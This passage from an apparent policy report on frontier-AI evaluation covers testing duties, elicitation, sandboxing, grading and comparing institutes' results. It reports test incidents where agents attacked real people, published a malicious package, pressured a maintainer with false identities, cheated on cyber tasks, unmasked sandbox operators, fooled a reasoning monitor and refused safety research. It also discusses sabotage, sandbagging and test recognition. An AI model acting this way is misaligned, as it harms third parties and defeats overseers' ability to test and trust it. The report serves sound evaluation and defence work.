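Companies have reason to aim for a lower risk level, and some earn it, as Alibaba and Tencent partly did by reducing their models' ability to attack networks. Others may change only the paperwork. In India, an auditor's higher rating overrides the organisation's own, but an auditor may never see a system that its owner rates "low". The Quint proposes that CERT-In check a sample of low ratings. If 10,000 systems have low ratings and 200 of them are wrong, a random sample of 500 would find about ten. Auditors would spend most of their time on harmless software, and the benefit would come mainly from the other 190 owners' fear of being checked next. Choosing the sample from systems with access to live networks or medical records would find more wrong ratings for the same money.

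Many systems also change after their only test. India's general audit rules require an audit before major changes but not minor ones (Das, 2025, *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*). A hospital could give its agent access to one more database each month for a year, and each step would count as minor. The remedy is to compare the system with its last fully tested version, so that small changes add up until they trigger a new test. The operator would have to keep a copy of that version and a list of every change since, which is tedious but cheap compared with the tests.

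Accidents are less reliable as triggers, because someone has to notice them. In October CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had read confidential records at Indian organisations. According to The Quint, the organisations learned of this only because the model providers reported it. No trigger works for published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer can only test more thoroughly before release and leave a wider safety margin, which means holding back some models that would have been harmless.

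Testing duties can also require more qualified people than are available. Suppose that ten companies each release two models a year that need the EU's full assessment, and that outsiders test each model for the four risks the code specifies: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. If each of these 80 evaluations takes five people 20 working days, the total is 8,000 working days, or about 36 people working full time. Europe could probably find that many. But the code's chairs warned that the Act's computation threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. Under the same assumptions, testing 200 models a year would take about 360 people, more than three times AISI's technical staff in early 2026.

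The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone, and recommended recruiting as AISI does, by using head-hunters and paying much more than usual. In India, The Quint counts 237 approved auditors but notes that CERT-In hasn't said how many of them are competent to audit high-risk AI.

When evaluators are scarce, a legislature can waive the testing duty, as the EU's code does when a search for evaluators fails, or make developers wait. Amuseonx warns against waiting, comparing it to bridge inspection by three firms with a nine-month queue, where "the shortage does the work a ban would have done". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated this problem and would have Congress's audit office review the market for evaluators every year. A waiver seems tolerable for a few years if it places some burden on the developer, such as a fixed addition to its safety margin, since otherwise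 a half-hearted search is cheaper than an evaluation. That burden would sometimes fall on a developer that had searched honestly. Applying the duty only to the highest risk level at first would also help, because the few available evaluators would then work where mistakes matter most.

Finally, a company can rewrite commitments it made to itself. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that the company would open even its strongest models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. Five months later the policy made openness conditional. The change was towards caution, but DeepSeek could reverse it just as quickly. Anthropic's bill drew a similar complaint from Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law. He said the bill was weaker than the framework Anthropic itself had published in June. Cimino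 answered that the draft didn't contain everything the company would like to see in law.

Developers that sign the EU's code must record how and why they changed their safety framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days. This lets the AI Office see when a developer weakens its framework, but doesn't prevent the developer from doing so. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers, because licensed verifiers would judge whether the framework was adequate as well as whether the company had followed it. Unless the government set a risk tolerance, those verifiers would in effect have to choose one.

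A simpler rule would let a company loosen its commitments only for models whose training begins after it announces the change. A company under pressure to release a finished model would then gain nothing by weakening its policy the week before. Companies might also promise less in the first place, so the rule would work best alongside a legal minimum.

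## Running the tests

A testing duty can specify who tests a model and when, but the testers still have to design the test. Most of the choices that make a result trustworthy come before the first run, when the testers turn the risk definition into a threat scenario, find tasks, set a budget and close off the test environment. After running and grading the test, they get expert review and write a record complete enough for someone else to repeat the work.

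### From definition to task

A threat scenario describes how a model could cause the harm named in the risk definition, specifying who or what acts, in which setting and with which tools. To test whether models reliably follow the goals people give them, which is one part of assessing loss of control, AISI chose a scenario in which a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company quietly sabotages the company's safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) then varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, the model's freedom to act alone and whether it faced replacement by another model.

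The choice of scenario also limits what researchers can conclude. They ran this test on four frontier models and confirmed no instances of sabotage, but the result doesn't show how the same models would behave with a hospital's booking system.

Testers then choose existing tasks or build new ones. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that they first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They should then survey the available tests, read some of the questions, and check that the difficulty suits the models. They also need a human score for comparison. For CBRN risk, tests range from quizzes to laboratory trials.

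New tasks take much longer to make than public ones cost to borrow, but the model can't have met them in training.

### The elicitation budget

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power. Too little of it can make a dangerous model look safe. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on agents' computing power changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving (*Updates on AISI's work*).

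The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts will probably fail if testers try once, but it has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries. Testers should therefore make as many attempts as the attacker in the threat scenario could. If the attacker could make a hundred, three are too few.

Testers should set a stopping rule before they see any results, because otherwise they can stop when the results suit them. The rule can allow a different number of runs for each task. AISI's free tool optstop, for example, keeps running a task while the estimate is still uncertain and stops once it is precise enough.

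Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers spend a week refining a prompt on the same 50 tasks they later use to score the model, the prompt may work only on those tasks. They can avoid this by refining the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

When testing bodies compare models, they should grade all of them in the same way but needn't give them identical prompts. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, a prompt that suits one model but confuses another will understate what the second can do.

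### Isolating the environment

Testers normally run an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which it shouldn't be able to reach other systems. The sandbox should also hide information about the testers, because an agent that knows it is on a testing body's computers has a strong clue that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

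Someone should confirm that a sandbox is closed by trying to reach the internet from inside it on the day of the test, with the same permissions the agent will have, because reading the configuration file isn't enough.

### Running, grading and reviewing

During a run, software gives the model its tasks and saves a transcript of everything the model does. Grading is simple when the task has a definite end, as in a "capture-the-flag" exercise, where the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data. Written answers are harder to grade, and testers often use another language model to do it.

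Automatic graders are most misleading when the answers that matter are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which experts judge 20 to be dangerous. A grader that finds all 20 but also marks 49 harmless answers as dangerous agrees with the experts on 95 per cent of the answers, yet it reports a rate of 6.9 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also notes that automation can lead testers to favour abilities that a machine can score easily.

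Even a task with a definite end can be scored wrongly. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the hidden data by an unintended shortcut earns the same score as one that broke into the network, so experts have to read transcripts as well as scores. They should read failures too, because a model that gave up when a tool crashed may still have the skill. Long runs produce more text than anyone can read in full, and AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help reviewers find the passages worth a closer look. One sensible approach is to review every success and a random sample of the failures.

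The record should include the exact model version, which safeguards were off, the prompts and tools, the budget, the grader, and every change the testers made and why. It should also account for runs that never finished. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on its Zero Energy network, it reported 11 successes in 11 completed runs and explained that an unrelated infrastructure fault had cut short a twelfth. Without that explanation, a reader couldn't rule out that AISI had left out a failed run.

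### Software and written guidance

AISI's Inspect, available since April 2024, handles much of this routine. It sends the prompts, lets the model use tools, runs multi-turn conversations and can use one model to grade another. AISI has since added a library of ready-made evaluations and a sandboxing toolkit. Shared software makes it easier for a second institute to repeat a test, but neither institute can use it to judge whether the test was worth running.

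NIST has published three documents that cover different parts of the work:

- AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.
- AI 800-3 deals with statistics. NIST's *New Report* criticises common ways of analysing benchmarks for hidden assumptions, poor estimates of uncertainty and confusion between different kinds of performance. For example, if a model reliably gets 60 of 100 questions right, its score on those 100 is exact, but its score on all similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent.
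- AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, describes a method for organisations that want to design their own assessment.

The method in AI 200-2 is called TEVV-Athlon, from "test, evaluation, verification and validation". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out four stages in which an organisation, starting from its own objectives, builds a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital group could use the method to test a bed-assigning agent on last year's records before buying it. The draft concerns the effects of AI systems in real use, so it would help the hospital more than it would help AISI with an unreleased model. The comment period ended on 6 October.

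Most of this guidance covers the easiest tests. The international network left uplift studies and evaluations of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies out of its document, and referred readers elsewhere for several of them. A new testing firm can therefore find careful instructions for multiple-choice tests, but much less agreed advice on the agent tests needed to assess the risk of loss of control.

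### How quickly tests wear out

A test is saturated when strong models all score so high that it no longer separates them. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks in four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the best model passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks in the spring of 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 100 per cent in two of the three groups of narrow tasks that Irregular, a private security firm, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 52 per cent in the third group, on evading detection, and did not break into fully hardened targets.

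For harder tests, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026.

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, and this time they planted no route to the target. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke through. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

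AISI ran these tests on a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. At the median cost of $168 a run, all twelve runs would have cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' work. The older GPT-6 Astra had needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 a run, while its successor needed about 15 hours. When models improve this quickly, a testing body has to start building the next test before it has used the current one.

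A test that the strongest models have saturated can still be useful for weaker ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach this level of skill during 2027. AISI could use Zero Energy to see when that happens, provided it keeps the test's details secret.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI said its findings should be read "as a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task can certainly do it, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt or allow enough time. A perfect score gives the least information about the upper limit of a model's ability, because nothing in the test was hard enough for the model to fail. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success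 rate of about 78 to 100 per cent, and with the ability to solve much harder networks.

However, the results are a floor only for what the models can do under the test's conditions, which were easier than AISI had planned. A configuration error, which AISI's own review missed, gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, though no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore don't set a floor for the models' ability to break in from outside. The network was also smaller than a real company's, had no security team, and lacked some recent software updates, so real attacks could fail more often than the test suggests, even if the models are more skilled than it could show. The next version will have stronger isolation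 inside the network and two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several models went beyond their tests and acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

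Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In all four, testers told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's mistake had left the connection open. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's.

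The connection should not have been open, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, but that search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, it has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards.

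OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, one of its testing partners. A misconfigured environment let a model reach the internet, where the name of its fictional target matched that of a real website. Irregular paused the evaluations, and OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and incident reporting.

AISI's own incident was different because the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise with seven models, and in 10 of them an agent acted against real people or organisations (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false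 identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The report is fairly candid about the institute's mistakes. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI had no monitoring on the test itself, so the alert came from general security monitoring, on the fourth day. Once staff saw it, they stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI says AISI informed it on 3 August, six days later. Staff probably spent some of that time reading the transcripts, but a developer with the same model in other tests would want to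 know sooner.

AISI now requires a reason each time it grants internet access. It is building finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also planned an independent review with METR. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it had missed.

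#### The replay study

In October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Repeatedly editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked, the model often agreed that an attack would do harm, but it still attacked in runs where it was free to continue. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse.

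When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These percentages describe what the models do when they are deep in a failing task with their safeguards off, not how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

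### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers cannot use the results to predict how it will behave in use. This can invalidate an entire test for loss of control. In tests of ability, it matters mainly if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 of 100 test scenarios. Testers will see about two cases of misbehaviour and report a rate of 2 per cent. If they discard the runs in which the model mentions being tested, and it does so in only half of the 80, 60 runs remain and the rate rises to just 3.3 per cent. Models don't always write down that they have recognised a test, so discarding these runs never fully corrects the rate.

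In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, which are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort relevant information. In one of the models, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), this result may be partly due to the models getting better at noticing when they are being evaluated.

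The incidents of 2026 showed that recognition can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation and used this to justify going on. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation as too confident, after finding that the model favoured whatever reading of the evidence let it continue. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning.

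Anthropic then rebuilt parts of the incidents as tests. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always correctly identified the setting as simulated, so the test does not show whether they would have taken the action in a real one.

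The most promising remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. Souly and colleagues built their sabotage scenarios so that none of the tested models could reliably tell the transcripts from records of real use. Their finding of no sabotage is therefore more credible than the same result from an obviously artificial test. But UK AISI notes that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which this method could miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 also frequently refused to take part in safety research, so there was less behaviour to judge.

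### Checklist before a test

1. Write down the threat scenario and the result that would change somebody's decision. If no result would, choose another test.
2. Have someone solve each task by the intended route, using only what the model will have.
3. Check that the developer has delivered the model versions and the information that the access agreement promises.
4. Set the number of attempts, the time and computing limits, and the rule for stopping early.
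5. Try to reach the internet and the institute's other systems from inside the sandbox. If the test needs internet access, name the person who approved it and the sites it covers.
6. Check that no fictional company, person or web address in the task belongs to a real one.
7. Tell the model which systems it may touch and which it may not.
8. Put someone on watch for the whole run, including nights, with the authority to stop it.
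9. Grade a sample by hand and compare it with the automatic grader, paying most attention to the rare, dangerous answers.

### Signs that a test is invalid

- All the models score close to zero, or all close to the maximum.
- Scores jump when testers double the time limit or reword the instructions.
- Many failed runs end with a crashed tool or an expired limit.
- A model does much better on public tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty.
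- The model reached the answer without doing what the task was supposed to measure.
- It mentions being tested in many runs, and behaves differently in those.
- Data leaves a sandbox that should be closed.
- The number of runs in the results is smaller than the number started, and nobody can account for the rest.

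## Making results comparable between institutions

Institutions can reach conflicting verdicts on the same model because they define a risk differently, because they test differently, or by chance. Each institution chooses its own tasks, prompts, number of attempts and grading methods. Two institutions that share a definition will usually agree if the model is far from the threshold or if they also test in much the same way, but otherwise they can easily disagree.

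### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose two countries both class a model as high-risk if it can solve at least half of a set of simulated break-ins. Their institutes test a model that has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on any single attempt. The first institute allows one attempt per task, reports 20 per cent and finds the model well below the threshold. The second counts a task as solved if any of five independent attempts succeeds, so it reports 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, and classes the model as high-risk. Both methods are reasonable under the definition, which doesn't specify the number of attempts.

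The countries could add the number of attempts to the definition. To guarantee the same verdict, they would also have to specify the time limit, the tools and the grader, and the definition would then be a complete test protocol.

They can't reliably convert one score into the other either. If the model always solves 12 of 60 tasks and never solves the other 48, it scores 20 per cent under both rules. Real test sets fall in between. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. If an institute publishes the result of every attempt, rather than an average, others can recount under their own rule.

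Suppose two institutes share a test protocol but define a risk grade differently. Both allow five attempts and report a score of 67 per cent, but one country's threshold is 50 per cent and the other's is 80. Their verdicts conflict, but officials can quickly see why, and each government can apply its own threshold to the other's figure. If two institutions can agree on only the protocol or the definition, the protocol is therefore usually the better choice, provided it tests something both care about. A country worried about power stations will learn little from a test of break-ins at a simulated office.

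Even when institutes share a definition and a protocol, their results can differ by chance. If two institutes each test a model on 60 tasks against the 50 per cent threshold, and its true pass rate is 55 per cent, the 95 per cent margin is about ±13 points, so a score anywhere from 42 to 68 per cent would be normal. Each institute has roughly an 18 per cent chance of scoring the model below 50 per cent, and about 30 per cent of the time exactly one of them will.

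This assumes that each institute draws its own 60 tasks from a large pool. If both used the same 60, they would agree more often, but an unlucky selection could put both on the wrong side of the threshold. Cutting the margin to ±5 points would take about 380 tasks, which is feasible for quiz questions but not for simulated networks that take months to build. A more practical rule would treat a result as undecided if its margin includes the threshold, and require the institute to run more tests. Chance matters much less for a model with a true rate of 80 per cent, which would almost never score below 50.

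### What the network's joint tests found

The international network of testing bodies has tried to find out how much such differences matter. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The United Kingdom is coordinating it in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

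The network held three rounds of joint tests in 2024 and 2025, which were mainly experiments in method.

| Joint test | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore, with further runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages including English |
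| Mid-2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models working as agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Mid-2025: hacking | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two public test sets |

#### The same questions, different scores

The first joint test is the best evidence that the testing protocol affects results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes put the same public questions to the same open model. On school mathematics, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test and around 95 per cent in the other two. The three teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that the gap came from different limits on answer length and different ways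 of extracting the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

The corrected scores still differed. The American institute got 96.4 per cent and the British one 94.8, a larger gap than their reported margins of error would explain. The British team had used different worked examples in its prompts, which may be the reason.

The reading comprehension scores differed more, although nobody had made an error. Britain got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7, on a scale that combines how many of the model's answers are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds. The American team had let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. If the threshold had been 80, only the United States would have reported that the model reached it.

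#### The same criteria, different graders

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second joint test, in which people in different countries applied the same written criteria. A response was unacceptable if it endorsed, enabled or encouraged the harm being tested. One prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, and the model gave similar answers in English and French. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough. In another case, a model accidentally repeated a password it was supposed to keep secret. The Chinese evaluator counted this as a successful attack, but the English evaluator did not.

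National law also affected which requests counted as harmful. A prompt about using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* without permission was meant to test whether models would help infringe copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so the request was legal there.

The written criteria still worked fairly well. When verdicts on the English and non-English versions of a prompt differed, the model had given different answers in more than 80 per cent of cases, and differences between human graders explained the rest. That figure may overstate how well the criteria worked, because the annotators could see an automatic grader's verdicts, which may have made their own more alike. In the third joint test, the organisers kept the automatic verdicts on a separate sheet.

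Two institutes would disagree much more if one used human graders and the other used a language model. The Japanese team compared the two methods on 400 answers from one model. People judged 81 of the answers unacceptable, while the automatic grader flagged only 41 of those and no others. An institute using human graders would have reported a failure rate of 20 per cent, and one using the automatic grader 10 per cent. No fixed correction would solve this, because automatic graders were mostly too lenient but were stricter than people in the Mandarin part of the third test.

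#### Agents

Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. In the third test, Seah and colleagues found that automatic grades differed from human grades on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. People also disagreed with each other about the same record of an agent's actions, for example over whether the agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others often chose "not applicable".

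Matching pass rates could have different causes. Agents resisted some hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian annotators suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as the agents' Farsi improved.

In the hacking tests, most changes to the set-up made surprisingly little difference. New prompts had no significant effect, and doubling the computing budget produced almost no extra successes. AISI later found that bigger budgets raise the scores of frontier models, but the two results don't conflict, because the models in these tests were fairly weak. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one model, whose average score on one test set fell by 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings. In their summary, the researchers mistakenly attribute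 this drop to the other model.

The choice of tasks mattered most. Model E solved about 68 per cent of one set of capture-the-flag exercises and about 11 per cent of the other, so two institutes could each test "hacking ability" with a respected public benchmark and reach opposite conclusions.

#### From joint tests to written guidance

The United States is not listed as a participant in the third test, although it attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The hacking tests also used the American centre's version of one test set.

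In 2026 the network concentrated on guidance. In February its members listed points they agreed on, such as reporting uncertainty and making methods repeatable in principle. They had not agreed on whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, which is a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

The guidance that followed in July, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lets evaluators choose prompts to suit their purpose, so it would have allowed the ten-point gap in reading comprehension. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could both follow it and still draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

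### Two institutes and one unreleased model

In 2024 the American and British institutes signed a memorandum planning at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. They went on to test two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December.

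Neither exercise shows whether the two institutes would have reached the same verdict. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes them as running "separate but complementary tests" on Claude. On o1, they worked together on methods and interpretation but ran independent tests and reported their findings separately (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Dividing the work this way makes sense when time with a model is short, because two different tests cover more than the same test run twice.

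The version of o1 that the two institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adapted their agents to work around the problem, and NIST warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. If the institutes hadn't noticed the problem, they might well have agreed on a score that was too low.

Small differences between versions of a model can matter as much as differences between institutes. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If AISI had tested the earlier Mythos Preview and the American centre the newer one, they would have had good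 evidence for different conclusions about what was nominally the same model.

With ten runs, though, chance is also a plausible explanation. Two identical models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time will differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a second network that no model had solved before, which gave AISI better evidence that it was stronger.

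### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Institutes that reach opposite verdicts can often find the reason without testing the model again. It is sensible to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Compare the exact model versions, and which safeguards were off.
2. Apply each institute's threshold to the other's score. If the verdicts then match, the institutes disagree about the definition.
3. Recount both sets of results with the same rule for attempts.
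4. Exchange some transcripts and grade each other's. Large changes point to the graders.
5. Work out whether chance could explain the remaining gap.
6. Rerun the model with the other institute's prompts, tools and limits.

The last step needs the developer to provide access again, so before a joint test, institutes should agree to keep transcripts and record every attempt. After the 2024 exercise, the three teams also discussed pre-registration, which means writing down the method before anyone sees a result.

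### Why institutes rarely compare results

Secrecy makes results hardest to compare for CBRN tests. An institute can't repeat a test if it isn't allowed to see the questions, and when two secret tests give different scores, the difference could have almost any cause. Canada's proposal to make the methods open but keep the content secret doesn't solve this.

A partial solution is for institutes to share results on reference models instead of their test questions. Each institute would run its secret test on the same five downloadable models and report only how it ranks them. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking less than 1 per cent of the time. Matching rankings would suggest that the tests measure something similar, though perhaps only general ability, so the set should include a model that is strong overall but weak in biology. The institutes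 would still have to agree on what level of capability counts as dangerous.

The institutions' mandates also differ. The American centre's stated focus does not include loss of control, so there may be no American results on it to compare with British ones.

China was not a founding member of the network (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*), and its own association did not exist yet. However, some Chinese laboratories could take part now. The Shanghai laboratory already uses Inspect, so a British team could repeat the laboratory's tests on an open Chinese model without a treaty.

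Rivalry over access makes comparison harder even between allies, because two institutes can't compare results on a model that only one of them has.

### Common standards, mutual recognition and shared tests

A common standard would commit institutions to the same written rules, as other industries have done. iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO 17007* describes a draft international standard for writing checkable requirements, which separates requirements from methods and from the rules of a scheme. Testing bodies could use the same separation to agree on a method while each government keeps its own requirement, such as the 50 and 80 per cent thresholds. The drawback is that standards develop slowly. In early 2026 NIST wrote that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", and within months models had saturated some of the tests those practices would cover.

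Under mutual recognition, each institution accepts the other's results without repeating the test. Developers would benefit most, because if ten network members each tested a model for ten days, one after another, the tests would take 100 days. Recognition depends on trust in the other tester. In Europe, the national bodies that accredit laboratories build this trust by having trained peers from other countries evaluate each body under a common procedure. European Accreditation, the association that runs the system, gives new evaluators a three-day introduction and assesses them. A British tester could similarly spend a month inside the American centre and report on how it works.

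Testing bodies should recognise each other's measurements rather than their verdicts, because a verdict depends on a definition that the other country may not share. Measurements must also be available and complete, and the American centre no longer publishes its research. If AISI relied on an American report that officials had softened, it would pass the error on to British ministers under its own name. Developers could also take their models to the most lenient participating institute.

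If institutes shared test sets, they would give every model the same tasks. This would remove the largest difference that Seah and colleagues found, and public sets take almost no effort to exchange. But each extra copy of a secret set makes it more likely to leak into training data, and a mistake in a shared set would mislead every institute that uses it. In one hacking task used in the third test, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

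Having each institute use its own code would have exposed such a mistake, as it did in the 2024 exercise. If all three institutes had run Singapore's original code, all three would probably have reported about 90 per cent in mathematics, and nobody would have looked for an error. The reading scores of 73, 78 and 83 were also more informative together than any one alone, because they showed how much the model's performance depended on the prompt.

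If a test has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability because of a flaw in its design, two institutes running that test will both miss the ability 30 per cent of the time. If they design separate tests with the same miss rate but unrelated flaws, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. The real gain is smaller, because testers read the same papers and hire from the same companies, so their tests have related flaws. Using separate tests also leads to more false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one of the two will raise one about 10 per cent of the time. That seems acceptable when testing for weapons abilities, since a false alarm usually means another week of testing.

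A few institutes that trust each other would probably do best to agree on scoring rules, the number of attempts and what a report must contain, and to share a small set of tasks to check that their equipment gives the same answers. They would design the rest of their tasks and prompts separately. Institutes that trust each other less could start by exchanging results on open models, which anyone can check.

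### The United Nations and an international agency

China has argued for placing cooperation under the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. However, China has since founded WAICO, which is outside the UN system.

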